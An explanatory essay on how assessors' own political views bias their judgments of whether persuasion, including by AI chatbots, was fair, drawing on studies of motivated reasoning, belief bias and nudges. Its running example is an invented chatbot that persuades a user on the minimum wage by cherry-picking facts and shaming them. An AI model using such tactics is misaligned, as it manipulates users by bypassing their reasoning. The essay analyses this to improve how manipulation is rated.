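# Myside and partisan bias in judging whether persuasion was legitimate

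## What assessors are asked to judge and how their own views can enter

When one party changes another's mind, an onlooker can ask whether the means were fair. Political theorists have long asked this about campaign advertising, and researchers now ask it about conversations between people and AI systems. The answer should depend on the persuader's methods, but onlookers usually have their own opinions on the disputed question and tend to judge persuasion more leniently when it favours their side.

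Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have doubts about raising the minimum wage. The chatbot replies that a raise would help local shops, because low-paid workers spend almost all their income locally, and that better-paid staff are less likely to quit. It doesn't mention the small businesses whose margins are too thin to cover the higher wage. When the user hesitates, it adds that most decent people would be ashamed to let their neighbours work for poverty pay. By the end, the user supports a higher minimum wage. An outsider then reads the transcript and judges whether the persuasion was fair. This conversation is invented, but Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote very similar arguments for participants in India, both for and against a national minimum wage, in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026).

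The outsider is an *assessor*, a person who judges a persuasive exchange in which they took no part. They make a *legitimacy judgment*, a verdict on whether a belief changed by fair means, which is separate from whether the new belief is correct. An assessor could think a higher minimum wage is excellent policy and still conclude that the chatbot used unfair means to argue for it. The *direction* of the persuasion is the side of the question towards which the persuader pushes, here the higher wage. Persuasion has a direction by definition. McKenna (2025) points out in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* that a persuader means to move someone's attitude a particular way and succeeds only if it moves that way. So an assessor with a firm opinion on the minimum wage will nearly always find the chatbot arguing either for their view or against it.

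*Myside bias* is the habit of judging arguments, evidence or conduct more favourably when they support one's own position. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013), in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, report that its size bears very little relation to intelligence, so recruiting more intelligent assessors would not obviously reduce it. When the position is a political belief or a party allegiance, the habit is called *partisan bias*. Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, reserve that term for favouritism that people are mostly unaware of. In their opening survey of 951 American visitors to a research website, Democrats thought the average Republican was much more biased than the average Democrat, and Republicans thought the reverse.

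The *agreement effect* is how much higher assessors rate the same conduct when it favors their own view than when it favors the opposing one. If assessors on both sides rate the chatbot's conduct 5 out of 7 when it favors their side and 4 when it favors the other, the agreement effect is one point. Estimating it requires matched persuasion attempts in both directions, and a gap does not by itself prove that bias caused it.

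AI developers can use legitimacy judgments to measure how often a system manipulates people, or to train it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes how human ratings could teach a model to avoid manipulative output. If most of the assessors favoured a higher minimum wage and graded persuasion in its favour leniently, that training would reward the model for pushing users towards the assessors' side and penalise it for using the same methods to push them the other way.

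### Rational persuasion and manipulation

One way to judge whether persuasion used fair means is to look at how it works. Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, and divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. *Rational persuasion* has transparent goals and respects the person's autonomy. It supplies relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, leaves room for reflection, and succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it. *Manipulation* influences a decision by deliberately bypassing or degrading the person's capacity to reason. The manipulator may exploit mental shortcuts and biases, or may misrepresent information. Deception, which deliberately creates false beliefs, is one form of manipulation. Coercion is not persuasion, because it forcibly restricts the person's options.

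The minimum-wage transcript contains some of each. The user can weigh and check the point about local spending. But El-Sayed and colleagues would class the remark about what decent people would feel ashamed of as social conformity pressure, one of the manipulative techniques they list. The silence about small businesses resembles another technique on their list, cherry-picking. They concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation, though important in theory, is hard to sustain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. Most real transcripts are probably mixed in this way, so an assessor usually has to decide how much the manipulative parts undermine the legitimacy of the whole.

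Some of what the assessor needs to know is not in the transcript at all. McKenna works with a definition by the philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, on which one person rationally persuades another only if four things hold:

- the persuader brings about the change of attitude;
- the persuader does so only by giving reasons for it;
- the other person changes their attitude because they recognise at least some of those reasons;
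- the persuader intends all of this.

McKenna gives an example close to the minimum wage case. Someone hears a string of arguments for higher taxes, does their own research, and changes their mind because of quite different reasons they find there. The arguments they heard did not rationally persuade them. A reader of the chatbot transcript can see which reasons the chatbot gave, but can only guess whether the user was moved by the point about local shops or the jab about shame. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts influence without a person's full awareness or understanding with honest argument that leads them to "authentically endorse" a new belief, but a transcript does not show authentic endorsement either.

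Philosophers have not agreed on what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families: manipulation bypasses reason, tricks people into faulty beliefs and feelings, or puts them under pressure that stops short of coercion. The shame remark is clearly manipulative on a pressure account. It is harder to condemn on a version of the bypassing view that requires hidden influence, since the user can see what the chatbot is doing. Two assessors who fully agree about wages could therefore still disagree about the transcript. This makes verdicts less consistent, but it gives assessors no reason to judge persuasion in one direction more leniently than persuasion in the other.

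### Harmful process and harmful outcome

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. *Process harm* comes from the manipulation itself. They hold that manipulation always causes this harm, even when the attempt fails, because it doesn't respect the person's ability to deliberate. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the attempt changes the person's beliefs or behaviour in a way that is bad for them.

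Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. Rational persuasion does no process harm in this scheme, yet El-Sayed and colleagues note that it can end badly, as when good arguments for a healthier diet lead someone toward an eating disorder. A chatbot might likewise give a café owner an honest and complete case for a higher minimum wage, and the owner might then vote for a law that closes the café. Manipulation can also turn out well. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, mention organ-donor forms, where changing the default greatly raises registrations because people tend to keep whichever option is already ticked. One may welcome the extra donors and still object that the method bypassed people's deliberation.

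A legitimacy judgment concerns the process, and the DeepMind definition of manipulation depends on what the persuader does to someone's reasoning, not on who gains from it. In a reversed version of the running example, another chatbot talks to a user who is inclined to support a higher minimum wage. It argues that small firms with thin margins would have to close and that one wage cannot suit both an expensive city and a poor village. It leaves out local spending and staff turnover. When the user hesitates, it adds that most decent people would be ashamed to put their neighbours out of work. This remark about shame is unfair pressure if the one in the original conversation was.

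Ditto and colleagues base this way of detecting bias on the principle of invariance, which they take from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The principle holds that a judgment should not change when only irrelevant details change, such as whether the same options are described by lives lost or lives saved. Which side benefits is also irrelevant when judging whether a process of persuasion was legitimate.

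The principle applies only to the extent that the two transcripts match. If one chatbot misstates the employment figures and the chatbot arguing the opposite side reports them correctly, the verdicts ought to differ, because misrepresenting information is part of what makes persuasion manipulative. The inaccuracy justifies that difference, and would do so whichever side the inaccurate chatbot argued for. Close matching is difficult, and Ditto and colleagues admit that explanations based on people's reasonable prior expectations are very hard to exclude completely.

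There is also a practical case for judging process on its own. People who disagree about the minimum wage may still agree that trickery is wrong. El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process harms partly because they see a widespread consensus against them, whereas they consider some harmful outcomes more open to dispute. That consensus may be more limited than it sounds. Nearly everyone opposes manipulation in general, but an assessor still has to decide whether a particular transcript contains any. Medical ethics has had the same problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines a patient's consent, but they agree far less about how to tell which forms of influence are manipulative.

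### Where the assessor's own view can enter

An assessor's opinion about wages can affect the verdict by changing how they judge the argument, the tactic, the persuader or the resulting belief. A single fairness score does not show which of these judgments it affected.

Assessors' own views can enter most obviously when they judge the argument, because the definition of rational persuasion calls for *relevant* facts, *sound* reasons and *trustworthy* evidence, and applying those words requires a view on the substance. A supporter of a higher minimum wage may find the point about local spending sound and forgive the omission of small businesses in a short chat, while an opponent may find the point weak and the omission damning. McKenna observes that a speaker who presents facts in a plain, seemingly impartial style can still be manipulative if the selection is slanted, as when a historian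 lists only a favourite figure's virtues. But noticing the slant requires some idea of the full picture, and the two sides of a contested policy have different ideas of what it is.

Assessors' own views may affect even their judgments of tactics, which seem easier to judge neutrally because a guilt trip looks the same whatever it is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if what someone plans to do is seriously immoral, making them feel guilty about it is perhaps not manipulation. An assessor who regards low pay as a grave injustice could then read the shame remark as frank moral criticism, while one who thinks a higher minimum wage threatens poor people's jobs could read the reversed chatbot's remark the same way. Accounts of manipulation as trickery face the same problem because they condemn inducing inappropriate emotions. Their defenders dispute whether "inappropriate"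 means by the persuader's own standards or as a matter of fact, but in practice the assessor supplies the standard.

In the 1964 American presidential election, Lyndon Johnson's campaign ran a famous television advertisement in which a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion, while a voiceover insinuates that his opponent, Barry Goldwater, was likely to start a nuclear war. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, notes that people often treat the advertisement as a paradigm of manipulation, although it is hard to find anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. A viewer who sincerely thought Goldwater would start such a war had grounds to call it a fair warning.

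Assessors also have to judge the persuader's goals and intentions, because rational persuasion requires transparent goals and manipulation, as Akbulut and colleagues define it, is deliberate. A transcript seldom shows either, so assessors infer them from what they know or suspect about the source. If they are told that a trade union runs the minimum-wage chatbot, a union member may see an honest advocate and an employer may see a propagandist. If the chatbot instead argued the opposite position for an employers' association, their judgments may well reverse. Some of this inference is reasonable, because a speaker's identity can be evidence of their intentions. It becomes partisan bias when assessors are more lenient toward a source simply because it is on their side.

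The belief the user ends up with may affect how an assessor judges the rest of the conversation. An assessor who shares that belief sees a user who came to understand something, while one who rejects it sees a user whom the chatbot misled. Part of this reaction is relevant to judging outcome harm, meaning whether the change of mind was bad for the user, because nobody can judge that without a view on what a higher minimum wage would do to that user. The mistake is to let that judgement influence the verdict on how the chatbot behaved.

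Research on content moderation suggests that people judge a process partly by whether they agree with its outcome. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) examined how legitimate people consider different ways of deciding what stays on a platform, including algorithms, expert panels and juries of users. Agreement with the decision mattered more than any other variable in the statistical model. In that model, legitimacy ratings were about 7.4 points higher at the highest level of agreement than at the lowest, on a scale with a range of 20, and agreement alone accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation in ratings. Participants were judging how someone else reached a decision about online content, not how a chatbot changed a stranger's mind, so the size of the effect may not transfer. But assessors of persuasion face the same temptation to rate a procedure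 by whether they like its result.

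## How agreement with a conclusion raises ratings of the argument

Anyone who assesses the minimum-wage transcript soon learns which side the chatbot is arguing for and reads each of its reasons with that in mind. An assessor who already wants a higher minimum wage reads that low-paid workers spend their income locally, finds this plausible and moves on. An assessor who opposes an increase looks for a flaw in the same claim. Perhaps these workers do much of their shopping online, or local shops would have to raise their prices. Assessors who look for objections to an argument about a contested policy nearly always find one, and they then report that the argument was weak. Both assessors believe that their opinion of the conclusion did not affect their rating.

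Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, developed this idea into a step-by-step model. Reading an argument automatically brings related material to mind, including the reader's own view of the issue. If the conclusion fits that view, the reader goes straight to evaluating the argument. If it conflicts, the reader first deliberately searches memory for anything that counts against the premise or the conclusion, and this extra search is the source of the bias. The reader then judges the argument's strength using the results of the search along with other considerations, some of which may be unbiased.

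A simpler explanation is that people know more arguments for their own side. If so, they should have about as many thoughts about a welcome conclusion as an unwelcome one. If the disconfirmation model is right, they should take longer to read unwelcome arguments and have more thoughts about them, most of them hostile.

To test this, Edwards and Smith gave 54 students 14 short arguments, one on each side of seven issues. One argument for abolishing the death penalty was that innocent people might be sentenced to death, and its counterpart was that an executed person will never commit another crime. The instructions told the students to judge only whether the conclusion followed from the premise, and reminded them that this was different from agreeing with it. On five of the seven issues, students with strong views rated the argument against their view about half as strong as the argument for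 it, and spent longer reading the opposing argument. The students then had three minutes per issue to write their thoughts about one of the conclusions. On the same five issues, those who disagreed with the conclusion wrote significantly more refutations than those who agreed. On the other two issues, death sentences for minors and blood alcohol checks, agreement made no reliable difference to ratings or reading times.

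The students wrote these lists after rating the arguments, so the lists show the objections to a conclusion they could think of, which may differ from what they thought while judging the argument. The reading times are better evidence of that, because the computer recorded them before each rating.

### Capital punishment, affirmative action and gun control

Edwards and Smith started from an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of capital punishment. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding the opposite. One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared them across states. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so that neither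 result had the better method overall. The students read a description of each study, criticisms of it and replies to those criticisms, and rated how well the study was conducted on a scale from −8 to 8.

Supporters of capital punishment gave an average rating of 1.5 to the study that found deterrence and −1.6 to the one that did not. Opponents rated both studies negatively, at −2.1 and −0.3. Supporters thus rated the study that agreed with them 3.1 points higher than the other, and opponents 1.8 points higher, averaging about two and a half points on a scale with a range of 16. Ratings of how convincing the studies were showed the same pattern.

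Edwards and Smith note that the experiment is best known for finding that the two groups moved further apart after reading the same mixed evidence. That finding relies on the students' own reports of how their attitudes had changed. The ratings are more relevant here because they show people disagreeing about how competently research was done based on what it found.

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, ran two experiments, with 126 and 136 participants, on affirmative action and gun control. Participants rated arguments for their own position as stronger than arguments against it. They spent a few seconds longer reading opposing arguments and, in the thoughts they reported, mostly argued back, whereas they accepted supporting arguments with little criticism. Participants who could choose which sources to read tended to pick those on their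 own side. An assessor of transcripts can't choose what to read, but may have spent years choosing sources this way and so already know many objections to the other side.

Ditto and colleagues left this work out of their meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, because its essays for and against each policy differed substantially in content. The objection is reasonable, since one set of essays may have been better. But better essays should earn higher ratings from both camps, so a difference in quality would not by itself lead each camp to prefer the essays on its own side.

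### Belief compared with the quality of the argument

Ratings of an argument should depend on its quality, so a natural way to gauge the effect of agreement is to compare it with the effect of quality. *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (2025), by University College London psychologists Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, reports three experiments that did this. Participants first said how true or false they thought eight political claims were, such as that abortion should be legal. They then read one argument about each topic and rated its quality.

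In the study described in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025), the good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, for instance that the rate of gun homicide in the United States is 25 times the average of 22 other rich countries. The bad ones restated the claim in different words or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. A separate group of 49 people compared the arguments side by side to check that the good ones seemed better. Most of that group were Democrats, which is a weakness in a study of political bias.

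In the first experiment, participants rated the good arguments higher, but their own beliefs affected the ratings roughly three times as much as the quality of the arguments did. Stating their beliefs first might have suggested to participants that those beliefs were relevant to the rating, so in the second experiment half of them rated the arguments before stating their beliefs. The results were the same.

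The third experiment in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and split the bad arguments into two kinds. *Authority-based* arguments relied on a well-known figure's endorsement, while *inconsistent* arguments contained evidence both for and against their own conclusion. One inconsistent argument printed in the paper begins with the claim that abortions are safe and protect lives, followed by a warning that abortion "promotes the idea that human lives are disposable", an appeal to women's bodily autonomy, and the conclusion that abortion should remain legal. Participants rated good arguments highest, inconsistent ones next and authority-based ones lowest.

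The inconsistent arguments also allowed a strict test of bias. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each preferred the version that matched their own politics. Better evidence for their own side can't easily explain this preference, because the two versions contained almost the same evidence.

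In a replication reported in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) asked 112 Americans to rate good and inconsistent arguments from 1 to 6 on how well the evidence supported the conclusion. Good arguments scored 0.68 points higher on average than inconsistent ones. Each step up the seven-point scale of belief in the conclusion added 0.20 points, so ratings were 1.2 points higher from someone who thought the conclusion extremely true than from someone who thought it extremely false.

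The headline comparison is therefore between the effect of moving across the whole belief scale and the difference between two particular sets of arguments. On these figures, two assessors' beliefs would have to be about three and a half steps apart before they affected ratings more than the difference between a good argument and an inconsistent one. The ratings of a mild supporter and a mild opponent, two steps apart, would differ by only 0.4 points. The ratio of the belief effect to the argument effect also depends on how bad the researchers make the bad arguments. It was about three in the first experiment and about 1.8 in the replication, and Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues found a ratio of around 2.5 in earlier work with the same task. Belief had the larger effect each time, but no single ratio will hold for every set of transcripts.

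The same replication found no sign that belief made people worse at telling good arguments from inconsistent ones. Agreement raised the ratings of both by similar amounts. If this holds for persuasion transcripts, an assessor with strong views on the minimum wage could still rank several chatbots sensibly if they all argued for the same side. The ranking would be unreliable if it mixed chatbots arguing for a higher minimum wage with chatbots arguing against one.

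Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues also tested an alternative to the fault-finding explanation, which was that a welcome argument might remind readers of other things they know in its favour, which they then credit to the argument itself. If so, they should later recognise more of its sentences, and also wrongly recognise supporting sentences that it did not contain. A surprise memory test did not show this pattern consistently across the arguments, so the researchers concluded that memory could not explain the effect.

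### The average across 51 experiments

Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 experimental samples from 38 articles, with 18,815 participants, all in the United States. Participants evaluated closely matched information that either suited or challenged their politics. The average effect was r = .245, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from .208 to .280. The average was .235 for liberals and .255 for conservatives, and a direct comparison within each sample found no significant difference. On this evidence, assessors from one side would be no more neutral than assessors from the other.

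Here r measures how closely ratings follow political agreement, with 0 meaning no connection. Squaring .245 gives 0.06, so agreement accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in ratings. With equal numbers of welcome and unwelcome items, this corresponds to a gap of about half a standard deviation between their average ratings. A developer rating persuasion transcripts might set the pass mark halfway between the two averages. If the ratings followed a bell curve and showed an effect of this size, about 60 per cent of transcripts would pass when the assessor agreed with their direction, compared with about 40 per cent when the assessor disagreed.

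The size of the effect varies widely between studies. Ditto and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a comparable study could lie anywhere between .003 and .486, or from almost nothing to more than a full standard deviation. They found a statistically significant effect in 39 of the 51 samples. The experiment by Lord and colleagues produced the second-largest effect, .643, probably in part because its 48 students had such firm views. The six samples on capital punishment, including that one, averaged only .248. Published studies averaged .266 and unpublished ones .139. A separate check for missing studies found no evidence of publication bias, but this difference is still a reason to suspect that the published literature overstates the effect.

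Researchers dispute how much of this average is bias, since people may have good reasons to doubt a surprising claim. Applying it to legitimacy judgments is a separate problem, because participants mostly rated studies, policies and politicians' conduct, or arguments in Deans-Browne and Singmann's experiments. They did not judge whether someone had changed another person's mind fairly. An assessor can find the point about local spending weak and still think the chatbot was entitled to make it, or can admire the argument and object to the remark about shame. A low opinion of the argument affects the verdict mainly because rational persuasion requires sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Ratings of arguments cannot show how much of the agreement effect carries over to verdicts on fairness.

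### Arguments with a logically correct answer

The quality of an everyday argument is partly a matter of opinion, because people who disagree about politics may also disagree honestly about what counts as good evidence. Syllogisms avoid this problem. A *syllogism* is an argument from two premises to a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Suppose someone argues that all policies that help the poor are popular, and a higher minimum wage is popular, so a higher minimum wage helps the poor. This argument is invalid whatever one thinks about wages, because a policy could be popular for some other reason. *Belief bias* is the tendency to accept an invalid argument like this one because its conclusion seems true, or to reject a valid one because its conclusion seems false.

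Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019), in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, found belief bias among both liberals and conservatives in three studies. Participants often failed to recognise valid arguments for the other side, and often missed the flaw in invalid arguments for their own. According to TherapyToronto's summary, *Study looks at how ideological beliefs can affect ability to identify flawed logic*, visitors to a research website judged 16 political syllogisms, half of them sound, and got 73 per cent right on average. In a second study, the bias also appeared among 1,489 people who had just been trained in logical reasoning.

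*Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (Keller, Hazelaar and colleagues, 2023) reports four syllogism studies and finds that paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect either. This makes it less likely that people know the right answer but give a wrong one to support their side.

The effect also appears outside the United States. The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams describes research by Julia Aspernäs, Arvid Erlandsson and Artur Nilsson, who tested a nationally representative sample of 1,005 Swedes. Participants did better on political syllogisms when the correct answer suited their ideology, especially on heated issues such as asylum and climate change. Political orientation did not predict how well they did on syllogisms without political content, so the result does not come from one side being worse at logic.

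These findings might suggest using opponents as assessors, because they are better at spotting flaws in the arguments they dislike. The trouble is that they also reject more of the sound ones. Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, separated the two effects with signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgments. Their participants read one-sentence arguments about spanking and television violence and decided whether the reason given supported the claim. Let *H* be the share of sound arguments that a person accepts and *F* the share of unsound arguments that they accept. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. Two measures follow:

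- discrimination, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), measures how well the person tells sound arguments from unsound ones;
- response bias, *C* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2, measures how reluctant the person is to accept arguments of either sort.

In Wolfe and Kurby's first experiment, belief changed how readily participants accepted arguments but not how well they told sound arguments from unsound ones. Two further experiments replicated this. In their illustration, one person accepts 80 per cent of the sound arguments and 40 per cent of the unsound ones, while another accepts 60 and 20 per cent. Both have a *d′* of 1.09, so they are equally good at telling the two apart, but *C*, which is higher for people who accept arguments less readily, is −0.29 for the first and 0.29 for the second. The participants behaved somewhat like the first person when they agreed with a claim and like the second when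 they disagreed.

The extra checking that unwelcome arguments receive may therefore do little for accuracy, though the evidence is mixed. In an earlier conference abstract, *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (2023), Deans-Browne and Singmann converted quality ratings into yes-or-no judgments and found that people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Another analysis of the same data did not show this, and they suggest that the two statistical models' different assumptions may explain the difference.

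### Reasoning ability

Keith Stanovich and Richard West published an Argument Evaluation Test in 1997. People read an argument, a counterargument and a rebuttal, then rate the rebuttal. The researchers compare these ratings with those of eight philosophy experts. According to Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, people's beliefs predicted their ratings more strongly than the arguments' objective quality did.

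Even if intelligence does little to reduce myside bias, intelligent people may still be better judges of arguments. They may notice more flaws than average on both sides and still notice more on the side they oppose. Their ratings would then be closer to an expert's overall, but they would still favor their own side's arguments as much as other people do.

Some researchers suspect that more intelligent people are more biased because they are better at inventing objections. Taber and Lodge found a larger bias among participants who knew more about politics, which fits the idea, but political knowledge differs from intelligence and usually comes with stronger opinions. *Ideological belief bias with political syllogisms* (2020) tested the idea by measuring cognitive reflection, the habit of checking the first answer that comes to mind, and found that more reflective people were no more biased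 than others.

The Swedish results were somewhat more encouraging. Left-wing participants who thought more analytically were more accurate on every kind of syllogism. Right-wing participants who thought more analytically were more accurate on non-political syllogisms and on those whose correct answer suited the left, but not on those whose correct answer suited the right. Analytical skill may therefore help some people judge arguments against their own side, but a reasoning test would be a poor way to screen assessors for partisan bias.

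## How approval of a goal changes verdicts on the tactics used

Assessors may also judge a tactic, such as the chatbot's remark about shame, by the goal it serves. The closest evidence on this comes from research on *nudges*, which steer people's choices without changing their incentives or removing any option. For example, an employer might enrol staff in a pension plan automatically but let them opt out. Critics call nudging manipulative, a charge that assessors of persuasion transcripts also have to consider.

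Who objects to nudging seems to depend on who is in government. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, recall that when David Cameron's government took up nudging in Britain, the complaints came mostly from the left, and a headline in *The Guardian* warned of mind control. When Barack Obama's administration did the same in the United States, the complaints came mostly from the right, and a Fox News commentator also spoke of mind control. The researchers ran four experiments to test whether people's opinion of a nudge depends on what it is for.

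### Five nudges and four political goals

In the first experiment, 462 American adults recruited online read neutral descriptions of five techniques: enrolling people automatically, prompting them to make a concrete plan, stressing what they stand to lose, asking them to commit publicly, and telling them what other people do. Each description came with an example of the technique in use. Two examples served goals that the researchers expected liberals to like (getting poor people to take up food stamps and getting teenagers to attend safe-sex classes). Two served conservative goals (getting high earners to claim tax breaks on capital gains and getting teenagers to attend classes on intelligent design, the view that life shows signs of a designer). The fifth had no political content.

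Each technique was paired with a randomly chosen example. One participant might read about public commitments in an example about food stamps, while another read about the same technique in an example about tax breaks. If liberals and conservatives reacted differently to the two versions, the technique's merits could not explain the difference.

Participants had to judge the technique in general. The question began "Putting this particular example aside", and the researchers reminded them in the instructions that policymakers could use the technique for many other purposes. Participants rated on five-point scales how much they supported and opposed the technique, and how ethical, unethical, coercive and manipulative they found it. The researchers averaged the six answers into one approval score.

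Liberals and conservatives each approved of the techniques more when the example served their own side's goal. The researchers estimate this gap at 0.62 standard deviations for someone who is very liberal and 0.26 for someone who is very conservative. The gap was in the predicted direction for all five techniques. The two figures average 0.44, the agreement effect for people at the political extremes. They differ because the liberal examples were somewhat more popular overall. On the researchers' straight-line estimate, a moderate would rate a technique about 0.18 standard deviations higher with a liberal example.

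This gap is hard to defend because participants were told to put the example aside. Someone judging one particular nudge might reasonably care about its purpose, but these participants were judging a method that any government could use for any purpose. They could perhaps reply that an example shows what governments are likely to do with the method. Even so, knowing that it can promote tax breaks reveals very little about whether it is coercive.

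The approval score is only a rough measure of legitimacy judgments, because it averages answers about ethics with answers about plain support and opposition. The six answers were correlated, so people who opposed a technique were also likely to call it manipulative. The average doesn't show how large the gap would have been if the researchers had asked only whether the technique was manipulative.

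### Government leaders and mayors

The second experiment kept the goal the same but varied the sponsor. Participants read about automatic enrolment and the Pension Protection Act, an American law that encourages companies to use it for retirement savings. Some read that the Bush administration had enforced the law and others read that the Obama administration had, both of which were true.

The other two experiments tested policymakers. In one, 107 senior state and local officials read about automatic enrolment in either food stamps or a tax benefit for high earners. About three quarters of them said they could directly affect public policy. In the other, 48 city mayors read about schools automatically enrolling pupils in classes on either safe sex or intelligent design. The mayors filled in a shorter questionnaire without the items "ethical" and "unethical".

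The table shows the estimated gap in approval, in standard deviations, for someone at each end of the political scale. Every gap favours that person's own side. The *p*-value is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if political orientation did not affect how people reacted to the two versions.

| Experiment | What differed between the versions | Very liberal | Very conservative | *p* |
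|---|---|---|---|---|
| 462 adults | goal of the nudge | 0.62 | 0.26 | below 0.001 |
| 355 adults | president who enforced the law | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 107 government leaders | food stamps or tax breaks | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.017 (one-tailed) |
| 48 mayors | safe sex or intelligent design | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.079 (one-tailed) |

The first experiment is by far the strongest. The second experiment's result depends on excluding 73 people who said they already knew about the pension law. There was a good reason to exclude them, since they would learn little from a president's name, but including them raises the *p*-value to 0.12. The comparison between the two presidents also rests on only 235 people, because the other 120 read a version that named neither. For the leaders and mayors, the researchers tested only for patterns in the direction they had predicted. Testing for both directions would roughly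 double those *p*-values, to about 0.03 and 0.16, and the mayors' result would then be weak evidence by itself.

The estimates also grow as the samples shrink, from an average of 0.44 in the largest study to 0.93 in the smallest. Politicians may be more partisan than the public, but small studies also often produce exaggerated estimates by chance, so the figures for the mayors are not a reliable measure of the effect's size. They still give some reason to doubt that professional experience would protect an assessor from this bias.

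Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of these four experiments, but some related findings have held up. Clearer Thinking's *Replication of two studies* repeated work by Fishbane, Ouss and Shah and confirmed that people are less willing to support nudges such as reminders to reduce missed court dates than to reduce other missed appointments. People also tend to think that defendants who miss court do so deliberately, which may be why they see less need for a reminder. *Who accepts nudges?* mentions a similar but weaker link: people who already wanted to do something were slightly more accepting of a default that steered them towards it. Neither finding concerns party politics, but in both, approval of a technique varied with its purpose or with people's own wishes.

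### Judging the technique without a political example

Tannenbaum and colleagues also asked some participants about nudges with the political information removed. In the first experiment, these participants read descriptions with no specific policy attached, and in the second, they read that "lawmakers" had enforced the pension law. The gap between liberals and conservatives disappeared, with a correlation between political orientation and approval of 0.00 in the first experiment and −0.06 in the second. People generally rated the techniques above the midpoint of the scale.

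Some people objected to government steering on principle. Without a political example, participants with more libertarian views, who wanted less government intervention, approved of the techniques less, with a correlation of −0.22. With an example attached, that correlation shrank to −0.10, while approval of the technique correlated at 0.30 with approval of the goal. Once people knew the goal, their approval of the technique was about three times as strongly correlated with their approval of the goal as with their libertarian views.

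The researchers explain this by *attribute substitution*, in which a person faced with a hard question answers an easier one without noticing. Few people have a settled opinion on whether planning prompts are coercive, but most know at once what they think of food stamps. Correlations between approval of the technique and approval of its goal or sponsor averaged 0.29 across the four experiments. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because participants gave their opinion of the goal or sponsor at the end and may have adjusted it to match their earlier answers.

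Removing the political information is one obvious remedy, though this is harder to do with a conversation about the minimum wage than with a description of automatic enrolment. The researchers also propose, but did not test, showing people examples from both sides of politics, because a direct comparison makes it easier to discount an irrelevant difference. In their first experiment, participants read liberal and conservative examples one after another, each attached to a different technique, and the gap still appeared. Comparison, if it works, probably requires people to see the *same* technique serving opposite goals at the same time. An assessor would then read both minimum-wage chatbots together and have to explain why the remark about shame was acceptable from one and not the other.

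People also take into account how influence works. *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy* reports that people consider influence less "undue" when it engages a person's reasoning, both for nudges towards healthy eating and for advice about voting. People seem to respond to both the means and the end, and a single rating combines the two.

### Outcomes that people consider morally required

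Many people would accept a compromise over capital gains tax, but on other questions they think only one outcome is morally tolerable, and a fair procedure may then count for less. The psychologist Linda Skitka calls such a position a *moral mandate*, a strong attitude that a person also connects to their core moral values, as many people do with abortion. *Exploring the psychological underpinnings of the moral mandate effect* (Mullen and Skitka, 2006) describes how people with strong moral convictions about an outcome judge the fairness of both the procedure and the outcome more by whether they got the result they believe in than by whether the procedure was proper.

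Skitka and Houston (2001), in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, gave 136 students a newspaper-style account of a burglary in which someone murdered a young married couple. The defendant was clearly guilty in some versions, clearly innocent in others, and of uncertain guilt in the rest. In half of the versions, the detective lied about an informer's reliability to the magistrate who issued the search warrant, and in the other half the detective told the truth. The trial ended in either conviction or acquittal.

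When the students knew whether the defendant was guilty, they judged the fairness of the outcome almost entirely by whether the verdict was right. The verdict's correctness explained 41 per cent of the variation in these ratings, and the fairness of the procedure explained 3 per cent. The detective's honesty seemed to matter only when guilt was in doubt, and that result fell just short of statistical significance.

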